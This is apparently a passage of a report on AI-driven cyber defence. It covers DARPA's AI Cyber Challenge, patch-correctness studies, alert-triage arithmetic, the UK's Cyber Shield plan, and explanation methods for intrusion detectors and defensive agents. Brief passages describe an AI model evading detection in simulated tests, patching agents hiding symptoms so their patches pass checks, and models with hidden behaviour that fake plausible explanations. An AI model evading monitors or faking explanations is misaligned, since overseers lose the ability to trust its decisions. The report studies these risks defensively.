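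| Team | Score | Prize | Main trouble in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | Produced nothing on one project's Java tasks |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | Largely stopped scoring partway through |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | Also stopped; lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | – | Lost 13.5 points for wrong submissions |
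| Shellphish | 135.9 | – | Configuration errors |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | – | A submission bug cost it most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | – | Its central machine ran out of memory |

Reliability decided most of the ranking. A single Wireshark task produced about a terabyte of files, which probably crashed both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. *SoK* concludes that ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have reached the top three if they had run without breakdowns. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Similarly, Mayhem went silent after round 40 in 2016, so that contest did not show all it could do.

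### Why a patch needs two tests

Suppose a hospital's laboratory program crashes when a patient's name is longer than 64 characters, and an attacker can use the crash to take over the server. A patch that rejects every name longer than 20 characters stops the attack, but the laboratory can no longer register some of its patients. This patch would pass a test that repeats the attack but fail a test of normal use that includes ordinary long names. Both tests are needed, because a patch that changes nothing would pass the test of normal use.

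Nearly all the finalists ran both tests and checked that the patched program could still be built. But both tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. *SoK* tested two general patching agents on the planted flaws, and experts then read every patch that passed all the automatic checks. They judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code wrong (38%), and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%).

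Some of these patches hid a symptom without fixing its cause. Where a program could loop forever, the agent just limited the number of iterations. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another was meant to check whether links inside an archive were safe, but rewrote them instead. A few patches introduced new flaws, such as memory leaks.

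The best contest systems did better. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. Shellphish reached 100%, partly by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. However, it submitted fewer patches, and its strict filter may have held back some good ones. Theori's rate was 32% and Fuzzing Brain's was 23%, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks. The more accurate teams tended to test a patch against several attacking inputs or have a model review it. If 80% of patches were correct, an organisation that installed 100 without review would still get about 20 faulty ones, all of which had passed their tests. For this reason, the contest's organisers checked the patches by hand after the final.

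### Tools from the large AI companies

Google and OpenAI have built similar systems, and the figures for them come from the companies themselves. Google reports that its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 flaws and said a human expert had checked each report before it was sent. In October 2025 the company said it had used CodeMender, a system that writes repairs, to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, all reviewed by its researchers.

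OpenAI introduced Aardvark the same month, and relaunched it in 2026 as Codex Security. It reads a project's code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sealed environment and proposes a patch for a person to approve. OpenAI said Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but nobody outside OpenAI ran the test. The result isn't directly comparable with the 86% in DARPA's final because the two sets of flaws differ. It also doesn't show how many false reports Aardvark made or how many of its patches people rejected.

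General-purpose models have since made large searches for vulnerabilities routine. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes Claude Mythos as able to uncover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in common software. In Britain, Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone still has to check each one, because it may be harmless.

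### Whether repair keeps pace

Automated patching probably does not keep up with automated flaw-finding, at least for real flaws. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched 80% of the planted flaws they found but, by *SoK*'s count, only about half of the real ones. By DARPA's count, the systems found six real flaws in C programs and patched none of them.

A patch also protects nobody until the software's maintainers accept it and its users install it. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of it. Few operators of critical infrastructure adopted the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five, and Nighswander blamed caution, missing permissions and confidence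 in existing staff. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US health department, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

Such organisations often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test. A hospital can't install new software on an infusion pump just to see whether anything breaks. Finding vulnerabilities faster may even make things worse for a while, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack those who haven't installed it.

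### Detecting intrusions

Detection runs without anyone approving each decision. Sensors compare files and connections with known signs of attack, or raise an alert when activity is unusual. People write and adjust the rules and decide what to do about the alerts. The NCSC's Early Warning service detects threats on a national scale. techUK reports that the service matched and sent out more than 50 million events in a year, though recipients still have to work out which ones matter.

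Security teams usually test their detection by staging attacks and counting how many they notice, so the count covers only the attacks they thought to stage. In Irregular's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection about half the time. This is one of the few measurements of how well detection works against a capable AI attacker. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists threat detection as an area that AI could improve, but gives no measurements of how much.

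### Judging alerts

Most alerts are harmless. Some are errors, and others are benign triggers, where the sensor correctly detects activity that is legitimate, such as the hospital's file migration. An alert triage agent collects the relevant logs, judges whether the alert points to an attack, and either closes it or passes it to an analyst.

An agent's accuracy is easy to misread because few alerts are real attacks. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real, and the agent correctly judges 95% of the real alerts and 95% of the harmless ones. On average, it passes on 9.5 real alerts and 49.5 harmless ones, so the analyst sees 59 alerts instead of 1,000, and about one in six is real. But the agent also closes one real alert for every 2,000 alerts it handles, or one every two days in a centre that receives 1,000 a day. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, so the centre may still detect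 it from another alert.

A program that closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time in this example. CrowdStrike, a security company, advertises that its triage agent agrees with the company's analysts more than 98% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of safety without the share of real attacks that the agent missed. It also counts any mistake that the agent and the analysts share as a success.

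An analyst who re-reads a random 100 of the 941 closed alerts has only about a 5% chance of finding the kind of miss described above. Feeding staged attacks into the queue gives a better estimate of how often attacks are missed, provided that the staged attacks resemble real ones.

The AI Cyber Challenge offers a small independent test of a related task. Its organisers sent out 13 warnings about code, of which 8 were valid. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish's judged 9. Neither result is impressive, since calling every warning valid would have scored 8, but 13 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain systems made no errors, but they judged only one and seven warnings respectively, because they relied mainly on matching a warning to a crash they had already produced. An analyst rarely has evidence of that kind because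 she cannot, for example, rerun a login to see whether it was an attack.

### Containing and recovering

Security software commonly takes small containment actions automatically, such as quarantining a file or blocking a known malicious address. Some products also take larger actions. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can disable an account or cut off a device during an attack without waiting for a person. Staff can usually reverse these actions.

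The penalties in the earlier one-machine decision roughly explain why some defensive actions are automated and others are not. If leaving an intruder alone carries a penalty of 10 points and wrongly blocking an obscure web address carries 0.1, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 1%. If cutting off a laboratory server carries a penalty of 5 points, the threshold rises to 50%. An organisation can therefore let software block addresses on weak evidence but still want a person to decide whether to cut off the server. The NCSC has a method for rating the risk of defensive actions in this way.

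Independent field measurements of how often automatic containment cuts off the wrong machine are hard to find. A company can count the isolations its staff reversed, but that count misses mistakes nobody noticed and includes correct isolations that a manager overruled. The possible scale of harm is clearer. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The crash was not caused by an automated containment decision, but it shows how much harm one error can do when defensive software has wide powers on many machines.

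Recovery depends more on people. Software can rebuild a machine or restore its files from a backup, but staff have to work out when the intruder got in. If an intruder entered a hospital's network on 3 March and the hospital restores a backup from 5 March, it may also restore the intruder's access. Staff also have to fix the original weakness and decide which services to restore first. They can check within minutes that a restored service works, but may need weeks of monitoring to confirm that the intruder has gone.

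### The UK's Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is a British plan to combine these tasks nationwide. Security minister Dan Jarvis announced it in April 2026, and the NCSC set out its proposal in July (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). Red agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, and blue agents would defend those systems in real time. Both would work within limits set by the system's owner, the government or a regulator.

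Peter Haigh of the NCSC listed six functions that the system would need, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* summarises:

- Reliable and explainable agents that can safely make significant changes to live systems.
- A secure way for agents in different organisations to identify, trust and work with each other.
- Automatic discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities.
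- Sharing of what one agent learns about a threat with the others.
- Scanning of important UK internet addresses to measure the country's exposure.
- Rapid national measures, such as blocking a known malicious domain everywhere.

A blue agent at one hospital might link an intrusion to a particular internet address. Red agents elsewhere could check for the same weakness within minutes, while a national filter blocked the address. A mistake would spread just as quickly. If the address belonged to a company that stores files for many hospitals, blocking it could cut them all off from those files at once.

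According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents would first identify flaws and threats, and later move on to automatic repair. That order fits the contest results, in which finding flaws was more reliable than fixing them.

Most of the public doubts come from security vendors that may hope to sell to the programme, but several are sound. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the findings of a huge vulnerability scanner. Rik Ferguson of Forescout supported the plan in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, but warned that in hospitals and similar places "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". Haigh himself wrote that the plan "faces significant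 delivery challenges".

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse objected that attackers mostly breach organisations through weak passwords and poor settings, not through the sophisticated AI attacks the plan was meant to counter. The attacks of late 2026 have weakened that contrast, because agentic frameworks such as ARTEX succeed by exploiting the same weaknesses. Red agents that looked for leaked passwords would help against both kinds of attacker.

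The programme now has funding but no announced deployment date. The October 2026 Budget gave its first phase £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British companies. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, notes that the Treasury did not say in its statement when the tools would go into use or how far they would act without human oversight. The government will also scope a regulatory sandbox, where companies could try out agentic tools under supervision. In its annual review in November, the NCSC described a five-year programme in which it supplies the platform and data and industry builds the tools. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that success will depend on execution as well as technology.

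### Defensive tasks by degree of autonomy

The table runs from the most autonomous task to the least and describes typical practice, which varies between organisations.

| Task | What the machine does | What a person still does | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting intrusions | Watches continuously and raises alerts | Adjusts the rules | Staged attacks; misses are hard to count |
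| Small containment actions | Quarantines files and blocks known bad addresses | Reverses mistakes | Complaints and reversals |
| Finding flaws | Searches code and proves a flaw with a crash | Reviews reports before they go out | Rerun the input that caused the crash |
| Judging alerts | Gathers evidence, then closes or passes on alerts | Investigates what the agent passes on | Staged attacks and samples of closed alerts |
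| Isolating devices and accounts | Acts alone in some products when confidence is high | Approves action on important systems, or can undo it | Later investigation |
| Repairing flaws | Writes and tests a patch | Approves and installs it | Repeat the attack, test normal use, then expert review |
| Recovering | Rebuilds machines and restores files | Chooses the backup and the order of services | Test each service, then watch for the intruder's return |

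## How can a single alert be explained?

Detection is the most automated part of defence, and its decisions are the simplest to explain. A detector gives a login, a file or a network connection a score, and raises an alert if the score is high enough. Researchers have several methods for explaining such a score, but these are designed for different questions and often give different explanations for the same alert. None has performed best in every test on intrusion data. Their clearest success so far has been exposing detectors that had learned the wrong thing.

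Suppose a clerk's account at the hospital logs in at 3 a.m. and uploads 4 gigabytes to an outside address. The hospital's detector scores every login between 0 and 1 and raises an alert above 0.5. With invented numbers, it might score four versions of this login as follows:

| Unusual features | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.1 |
| Login hour only | 0.3 |
| Large upload only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

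### Sharing out the score

Together, the two unusual features raise the score by 0.8. The hour adds 0.2 on its own and the upload adds 0.3 on its own, which leaves 0.3 that appears only when they occur together. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing out such a total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. Applied to a detector, it introduces the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

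| Order | Hour adds | Upload adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hour first | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Upload first | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares of 0.35 and 0.45 add up to the full rise of 0.8. For a detector with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* of the other features, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of features in the group. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

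Researchers call this kind of explanation a feature attribution. It shows which features raised the score and by how much, but not whether the login was an attack. Each feature's share of the score would be the same if the clerk was sending a planned archive to a supplier overnight.

### How SHAP estimates the shares

Two features need four scores, and each extra feature doubles that number. One popular intrusion dataset describes each connection with 78 features, which gives about 3 × 10²³ combinations. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values without scoring every combination. Its general version, KernelSHAP, runs the detector on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them much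 faster.

The time needed to compute explanations still varies greatly between detectors. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, applied TreeSHAP to 5,000 records of traffic from a test network of internet-connected devices. The explanations took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, although both are collections of decision trees. The random forest's 0.14 seconds per explanation is fast enough for a centre with 1,000 alerts a day, but too slow for a small gateway that has to explain every connection.

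Handling the features left out of a combination is harder. A detector can't score a login that has no hour, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data, and the choice of background changes the shares. If the background consists of ordinary daytime logins, the hour's share is 0.35. If it consists of logins by night staff at the same hour, the starting score is already 0.3, and SHAP attributes the whole remaining rise of 0.6 to the upload and none to the hour. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the clerk with daytime colleagues and the second with the night shift. An analyst who sees only the shares can't tell which comparison SHAP made.

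Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the detector records the upload's size twice, in bytes and in packets, and treats the upload as large if either figure is high. The Shapley values become 0.4 for the hour, 0.2 for the bytes and 0.2 for the packets. The hour now ranks first, although neither the login nor its score has changed.

Correlated features can also lead SHAP to run the detector on traffic that could not exist, such as 4 gigabytes in three packets. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call this domain blindness. In real network records, for example, the largest packet in a connection can't be smaller than the average one, and some fields apply to only one protocol. The detector's training data contains no records that break these rules, so its score for one is close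 to arbitrary, but that score still goes into the explanation. Some versions of SHAP account for correlations, but they need a reliable model of how the features vary together.

### A simple model around one case

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single decision in four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the case, such as the same login at other hours and with other upload sizes.
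2. Run the detector on each version and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted scores, and report its largest coefficients.

With equal weights on the four logins above, the best linear fit has slopes of 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values. It misses every score by 0.075 because a linear model can't represent the extra effect of the two features together. If LIME instead ignored the ordinary login as too distant, the slopes would be 0.5 and 0.6. This fit matches the other three scores exactly but predicts an impossible −0.2 for the ordinary login. LIME therefore gives a local explanation, estimating how the score would have changed if this login had been slightly different.

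*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology, where a neural network sorted alerts into important and irrelevant ones. For one important alert, LIME's reasons included the alert type being very rare among comparable alerts, which an analyst can check.

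However, the explanation describes the simple model, which may not match the detector well even near the case being explained. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) therefore recommends checking how closely the two agree there. In the example, an analyst who saw the error of 0.075 would know to treat the slopes as approximate.

### What would have prevented the alert

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision. The clerk's login would have scored 0.4 at an ordinary hour, or 0.3 with an upload of ordinary size. Either change is a candidate because it would have kept the score below the 0.5 threshold and prevented the alert. If the threshold were 0.35, only the smaller upload would have prevented it.

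This kind of explanation suits how people ask for reasons, because they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. It also gives the analyst something definite to investigate. For example, if the alert depends on the hour, she can check the clerk's shifts.

But finding the smallest change requires a way to compare different features, since the data doesn't determine whether moving a login by six hours is a bigger change than removing 3 gigabytes from an upload. The method also has to exclude changes that make no sense, such as a 4-gigabyte upload that took no time. When several changes would work, an analyst who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the other features didn't matter.

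### Picking out a chain of events

Some alerts concern a pattern of events on a computer. Detectors for such patterns often use a provenance graph, where points represent programs, files and network connections, and lines represent events, such as a program reading a file. A list of how much each feature contributed to the alert is of little use here, because the connections between events are what is suspicious.

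*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector that predicts the type of each new event from earlier events. The worse the prediction is, the more suspicious the event is. In the paper's running example, a web server starts a command shell, which reads a password file and opens an outside connection. Each event may be innocent alone, but a web server rarely starts a shell.

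One method explains the alert by searching for a small set of events that would still produce a high suspicion score without the others. It gives every event a weight, then gradually adjusts the weights to keep the score close to the original while penalising each event it retains. The remaining events are the ones that, taken together, made the activity look like an attack.

An alert's explanation can be unstable because logs contain a lot of redundant information, so several sets of events may explain the alert equally well. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that slightly different starting weights could lead to different sets, so they added a method that averages many possible sets. The method also estimates how certain each event's importance is, but the finished report omits this estimate, which an analyst would need to recognise a tentative explanation.

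Explaining one event takes 3 to 5 seconds. The test attack covered five 15-minute windows, and the system selects up to 25 events in each, so explaining a full set of 125 events one after another would take about 6 to 10 minutes. That is quick enough for an investigation but too slow for an analyst who has to decide at once whether to cut off a server. The evidence comes from only one attack on one machine, recorded in a 2018 exercise.

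### Copying the detector with a decision tree

The methods so far explain one alert at a time. A surrogate decision tree shows how the detector behaves in general by imitating it across many cases. Developers train the tree on the detector's outputs rather than the correct answers, so a good surrogate also reproduces the detector's mistakes.

| Method | Question it answers for an analyst | Main weakness |
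|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Which features raised this score, and by how much? | Depends on the comparison group and on correlated features |
| LIME | How would the score respond to small changes? | The simple model may fit badly |
| Counterfactual | What would have prevented this alert? | Several answers may be equally good |
| Graph explanation | Which chain of events looked suspicious? | Different runs may select different events |
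| Surrogate tree | What rules does the detector seem to follow in general? | May agree with the detector for different reasons |

### What TRUSTEE found

TRUSTEE is the best-known use of surrogate trees in network security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) applied it to published detectors in *AI/ML for Network Security*. TRUSTEE trains a tree on a random part of the data, typically 30%, and finds the cases where the tree's output differs from the detector's. It adds those cases to the data, labelled with the detector's outputs, and trains another tree. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that best matches the detector and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most cases. It repeats the whole process about ten times and selects the tree most similar to the others, to reduce the risk of an unrepresentative result.

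The trees led Jacobs and colleagues to suspect that several detectors with nearly perfect published results relied on accidental patterns in their data. The researchers then tested this suspicion on altered or new data. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Task | What the detector relied on | Result of the further test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic from a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection | A difference in how the two kinds of traffic had been recorded | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when the first 128 of 784 bytes were altered |
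| Detecting attacks on Heartbleed, a flaw that makes a server leak data from its memory | The size and timing of replies in the one attack pattern in the data | It detected none of 1,000 new attacks with different timing |
| Telling several types of attack from harmless traffic | Traces of which machines had generated the attacks | Average F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.282 on a real campus network |
| Detecting infection by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices | The sheer volume of traffic | Slower attacks scored about the same as harmless traffic |

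Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position in the data held different kinds of information. A decision tree that checked only three bytes matched every decision the neural network made on the test data. The task didn't need a neural network, and neither model had learned anything about VPNs.

However, when Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes, the network's results did not change, because it had also learned shortcuts from the surrounding bytes. The tree had perfect fidelity, meaning that it always gave the same answer as the network, but it was not faithful, because it reached that answer in a different way. The tree was also unfaithful for Heartbleed. Its main branch used the size of the server's replies, but the new attacks had replies of similar size and still escaped detection, so timing must have mattered as well. A surrogate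 tree is therefore useful for suggesting what a detector relies on, but only a test on the detector itself can confirm it.

Jacobs and colleagues stress that their seven cases don't represent the whole field, since they could study only detectors with public code and data. They also warn that finding no shortcut doesn't prove that a detector is sound. Their tool needs an expert, because only someone who knows how the recordings were made can recognise a meaningless byte.

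Removing a shortcut usually requires better data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used TRUSTEE's trees to find a shortcut, collected new data without it and retrained the models. The new trees exposed another shortcut, and no obvious one remained after a further round of collection. LIME and SHAP had pointed to the same features as the trees, but the researchers considered those results insufficient evidence on their own. An attribution can show that a feature mattered in particular cases without showing that the detector's whole strategy depends on it.

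The hospital in the earlier example could have found the false explanation for its server's isolation in the same way. A tree fitted to the system's decisions might have split on the maintenance account instead of file renaming, and a developer could then have tested whether the system was relying on that account.

### How far the methods agree

Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, hoped that explainable detectors would raise fewer false alarms and need less human oversight. Those benefits depend on whether the explanations are faithful, and two recent comparisons reached different conclusions about which methods produce faithful ones.

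Both comparisons covered SHAP, LIME and two methods designed for neural networks. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how sensitive the score is to each feature along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced features with neutral values and checked whether the score changed most for the features with the largest shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares predicted the changes perfectly, and 0 that they had no predictive value.

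| Method | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard version | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, respecting network rules | Kalakoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues averaged their results over four public datasets, while Kalakoti and colleagues used 2,000 alerts from the Tallinn centre. The exact calculations also differ, so only the order within a column is meaningful. SHAP ranks first in one study and third in the other. A hospital therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking and would have to test the candidates on its own detector.

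Tests of faithfulness that replace a feature with an average value can also create an impossible record, so a low score may reflect the detector's odd response to that record rather than a bad explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes such replacement tests as severely limited.

Stability is easier to measure but also easy to misread. In the Tallinn study, small changes to an alert hardly affected DeepLIFT's explanation (0.0008, where lower is more stable) but changed LIME's considerably (0.36). El-Mahmoud and colleagues instead ran LIME repeatedly on the same record, and in 6 of 12 settings standard LIME listed the same top features every time. When they made LIME's artificial records obey the network rules, the average overlap between runs in those settings fell to 0.575. They also changed how LIME sampled records, so they can't tell which change caused the drop.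 Even so, LIME's perfect consistency was clearly weak evidence that it had found the right features.

Stability also depends on the detector. Tolay made small changes to records that did not change the detector's classification. The random forest's explanations were the most stable overall, while XGBoost's top-ranked features changed more often. XGBoost was the better detector on most measures and its explanations took far less computation, so a developer may have to give up some stability to get those advantages.

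The lists of important features from different explanations often have little in common. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of explanations on each dataset. The explanations in a pair differed in the detector, the explanation method or both, and their top-five lists typically had about two features in common. Some disagreement is natural when the detectors differ, but on one dataset LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network, with a rank correlation of −0.14.

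*Extending XReason* (2025) compares SHAP and LIME with a formal method that identifies a minimal set of features responsible for a prediction and can prove the result correct. The average rank correlation with the formal method was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP and LIME, because the formal method only sorts features into two groups, which a full ranking could never match perfectly. It also doesn't estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction, as SHAP and LIME do.

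Kalakoti and colleagues also checked the explanations against five features that the centre's analysts considered important. DeepLIFT's top features included about two-thirds of them, and Integrated Gradients' included about one-third. This result shows that the explanations are plausible, but it is little evidence that they are faithful, because if a detector had learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation should differ from the analysts' choices. Studies with people are needed to find out whether plausible explanations help analysts make better decisions.

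### Whether to explain or to simplify

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should avoid this problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. Any less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features such as the hour of a login.

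Jacobs and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but they consider interpretable models generally impractical for network security. Raw traffic has thousands of possible features, and experts would have to work out by hand which ones matter. Size is also an obstacle. The tree for their Heartbleed detector had 899 nodes before pruning, too many for anyone to grasp as a whole, even though each node was a simple yes-or-no test.

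Their results nevertheless partly support Rudin. A tiny decision tree matched the neural network for VPN traffic, and complex detectors lost much of the accuracy that seemed to justify them when they were tested on new data. A fair comparison of simple and complex models would therefore use traffic from a network that didn't supply the training data. An interpretable model can also learn a shortcut, but a developer can see it in the model itself without having to trust a copy.

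How far each side is right probably depends on the data. For a login alert based on a dozen meaningful features, a short decision tree or a points system seems the better starting point, and a developer who prefers something more complex should have to show that it catches more attacks. For raw packets or a graph of millions of events, there may be no readable model that performs well enough. The hospital would then have to rely on post-hoc explanations and check them by testing the detector.

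### Manipulated explanations

In security, someone may want the explanation to be wrong. LIME and SHAP work by running artificial records through a detector, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model was able to treat such records differently from real ones. A dishonest supplier could use this to make a detector's decisions appear to have legitimate reasons. Other researchers have altered inputs to change both the decision and its explanation, or trained a model with hidden behaviour that later distorts its explanations. Tampering with the model requires access to it or to its training data, whereas an outside attacker can usually control only the traffic.

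One proposed defence is to keep the artificial records within the rules of real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explanation method tests detectors only on records that follow these rules, two detectors that respond identically to all such records will receive the same explanation. A detector could then not distort its explanations only by behaving differently on impossible traffic. But a record can follow every rule and still be unrealistic enough for a manipulated model to distinguish it from real traffic. The researchers have not tested the defence against attackers who target the explanations.

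They did test ordinary attempts to fool the detector, after correcting any values that broke the rules. The two steadiest methods were the rule-respecting versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, but their average similarity to the original explanation was only 0.45 and 0.41, where 1 would mean no change in the relative shares. The rule-respecting versions of LIME and SHAP did worse than the standard ones. Some change is appropriate, though, because a faithful explanation should change if the basis for the detector's decision changes.

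Comparing several explanation methods is another possible safeguard, since an attacker would have to manipulate the results of all of them. But disagreement between methods is currently a poor sign of an attack, because their results also often differ when there is no attack.

### Explanations that reveal too much

A faithful explanation shows how the detector works, which an attacker could use. Counterfactuals carry the most obvious risk because they show what would have avoided an alert. An attacker who collects many explanations of any kind could also train a copy of the detector and study it in private.

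*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) examines such copying with credit and loan data. Its proposed defence, FaithfulDefense, selects from explanations that are all true of the model, aiming to reveal as little as possible about the rest of it. In the tests, every case that matched one of these explanations received the decision the explanation gave. With LIME, 3% to 20% of the cases that should have received a different decision still matched an explanation, depending on the dataset. A model can therefore be protected without making its explanations vague or inaccurate. The method has not yet been shown to work for intrusion detectors, whose opponents adapt.

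The risk also depends on who receives the explanations. A bank may have to explain its decision to every rejected applicant, but a hospital can keep its detector's explanations within the security team and log who reads them. If it blocks a clerk's account, it can tell the clerk only that the login looked unusual. Explanations from a commercial detector are harder to keep secret, because an attacker may be able to buy the same product and query it freely.

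## How can a sequence of actions be explained?

Explaining a sequence of actions means explaining the policy behind it, which selects each action partly for its possible later effects. Some methods show how a policy trades one cost against another, while others show what it usually does or which inputs it depends on. Two proposals from 2026 use explanation-quality scores to train an agent or to block its actions. A high score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because training can raise the score without making the explanation more accurate. None of the five main studies of cyber agents tested its explanations on people.

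### Why a policy is harder to explain than an alert

An alert depends on one score for one event. Suppose instead that the hospital's defensive agent sets up a decoy beside the laboratory server at 2:38 a.m. and isolates the server at 2:50.

The decoy helps only if an intruder attacks it later, so an explanation based on the state of the network at 2:38 would leave out its purpose. The isolation is based on a guess about whether an intruder controls the server. It protects the files but cuts doctors off from their results.

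The analyst could apply SHAP to the decision to isolate the server by treating the probability of that action as the score. She would learn which inputs raised the probability, but not what the policy would gain or give up by isolating the server.

### Splitting the reward into its parts

Reward decomposition makes such a trade-off visible. Developers usually add several penalties together into one reward, and the agent learns to predict only the total. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate prediction for each penalty:

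*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*damage(*s*, *a*) + *Q*service(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*), known as a Q-value, is the total reward that the agent predicts if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy afterwards. With invented values, the hospital's agent might compare two actions like this:

| | Intrusion damage | Lost service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Wait | −7 | 0 | −7 |
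| Advantage of isolating | +6 | −3 | +3 |

The agent isolates the server because this avoids 6 points of damage and loses only 3 points of service. The totals would show only that −4 is better than −7. Splitting them into damage and service lets the analyst dispute either figure. If she knows that surgeons are waiting for urgent results, she may think that 3 points is too low a penalty for losing the server. Isolation stops being the better choice once that penalty exceeds 6 points.

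The predictions cover the future, so the 7 points for waiting include damage that an intruder might do after spreading to other machines. But the predictions don't show the probability that there is an intruder. A 70% chance of an intruder who would do 10 points of damage gives a loss of 7, and so does a 7% chance of one who would do 100. The analyst would want to know which it was, because the evidence of an intrusion is strong in the first case and weak in the second. The method also can't reveal a type of loss that the developers left out of the reward, such as harm to patients.

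Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the split values are the basis for its choice. With PPO, the actor chooses and the critic only helps to train it. A developer could split the critic's predictions, but the actor might still choose an action that doesn't lead to the highest predicted value.

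The reward in CAGE 2 would be easy to decompose because it is already a sum of penalties for lost machines, disruption and restorations. The main studies of how CAGE 2 defenders behave have used other methods.

### Summarising what an agent does

A policy summary describes an agent's behaviour over many situations, for example by counting its actions or drawing the paths it usually takes from one situation to the next. In an early example from cyber defence, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recorded what the two active CAGE 2 attackers did in CybORG and drew their actions and results as graphs. The two attackers' graphs differed within the first four steps.

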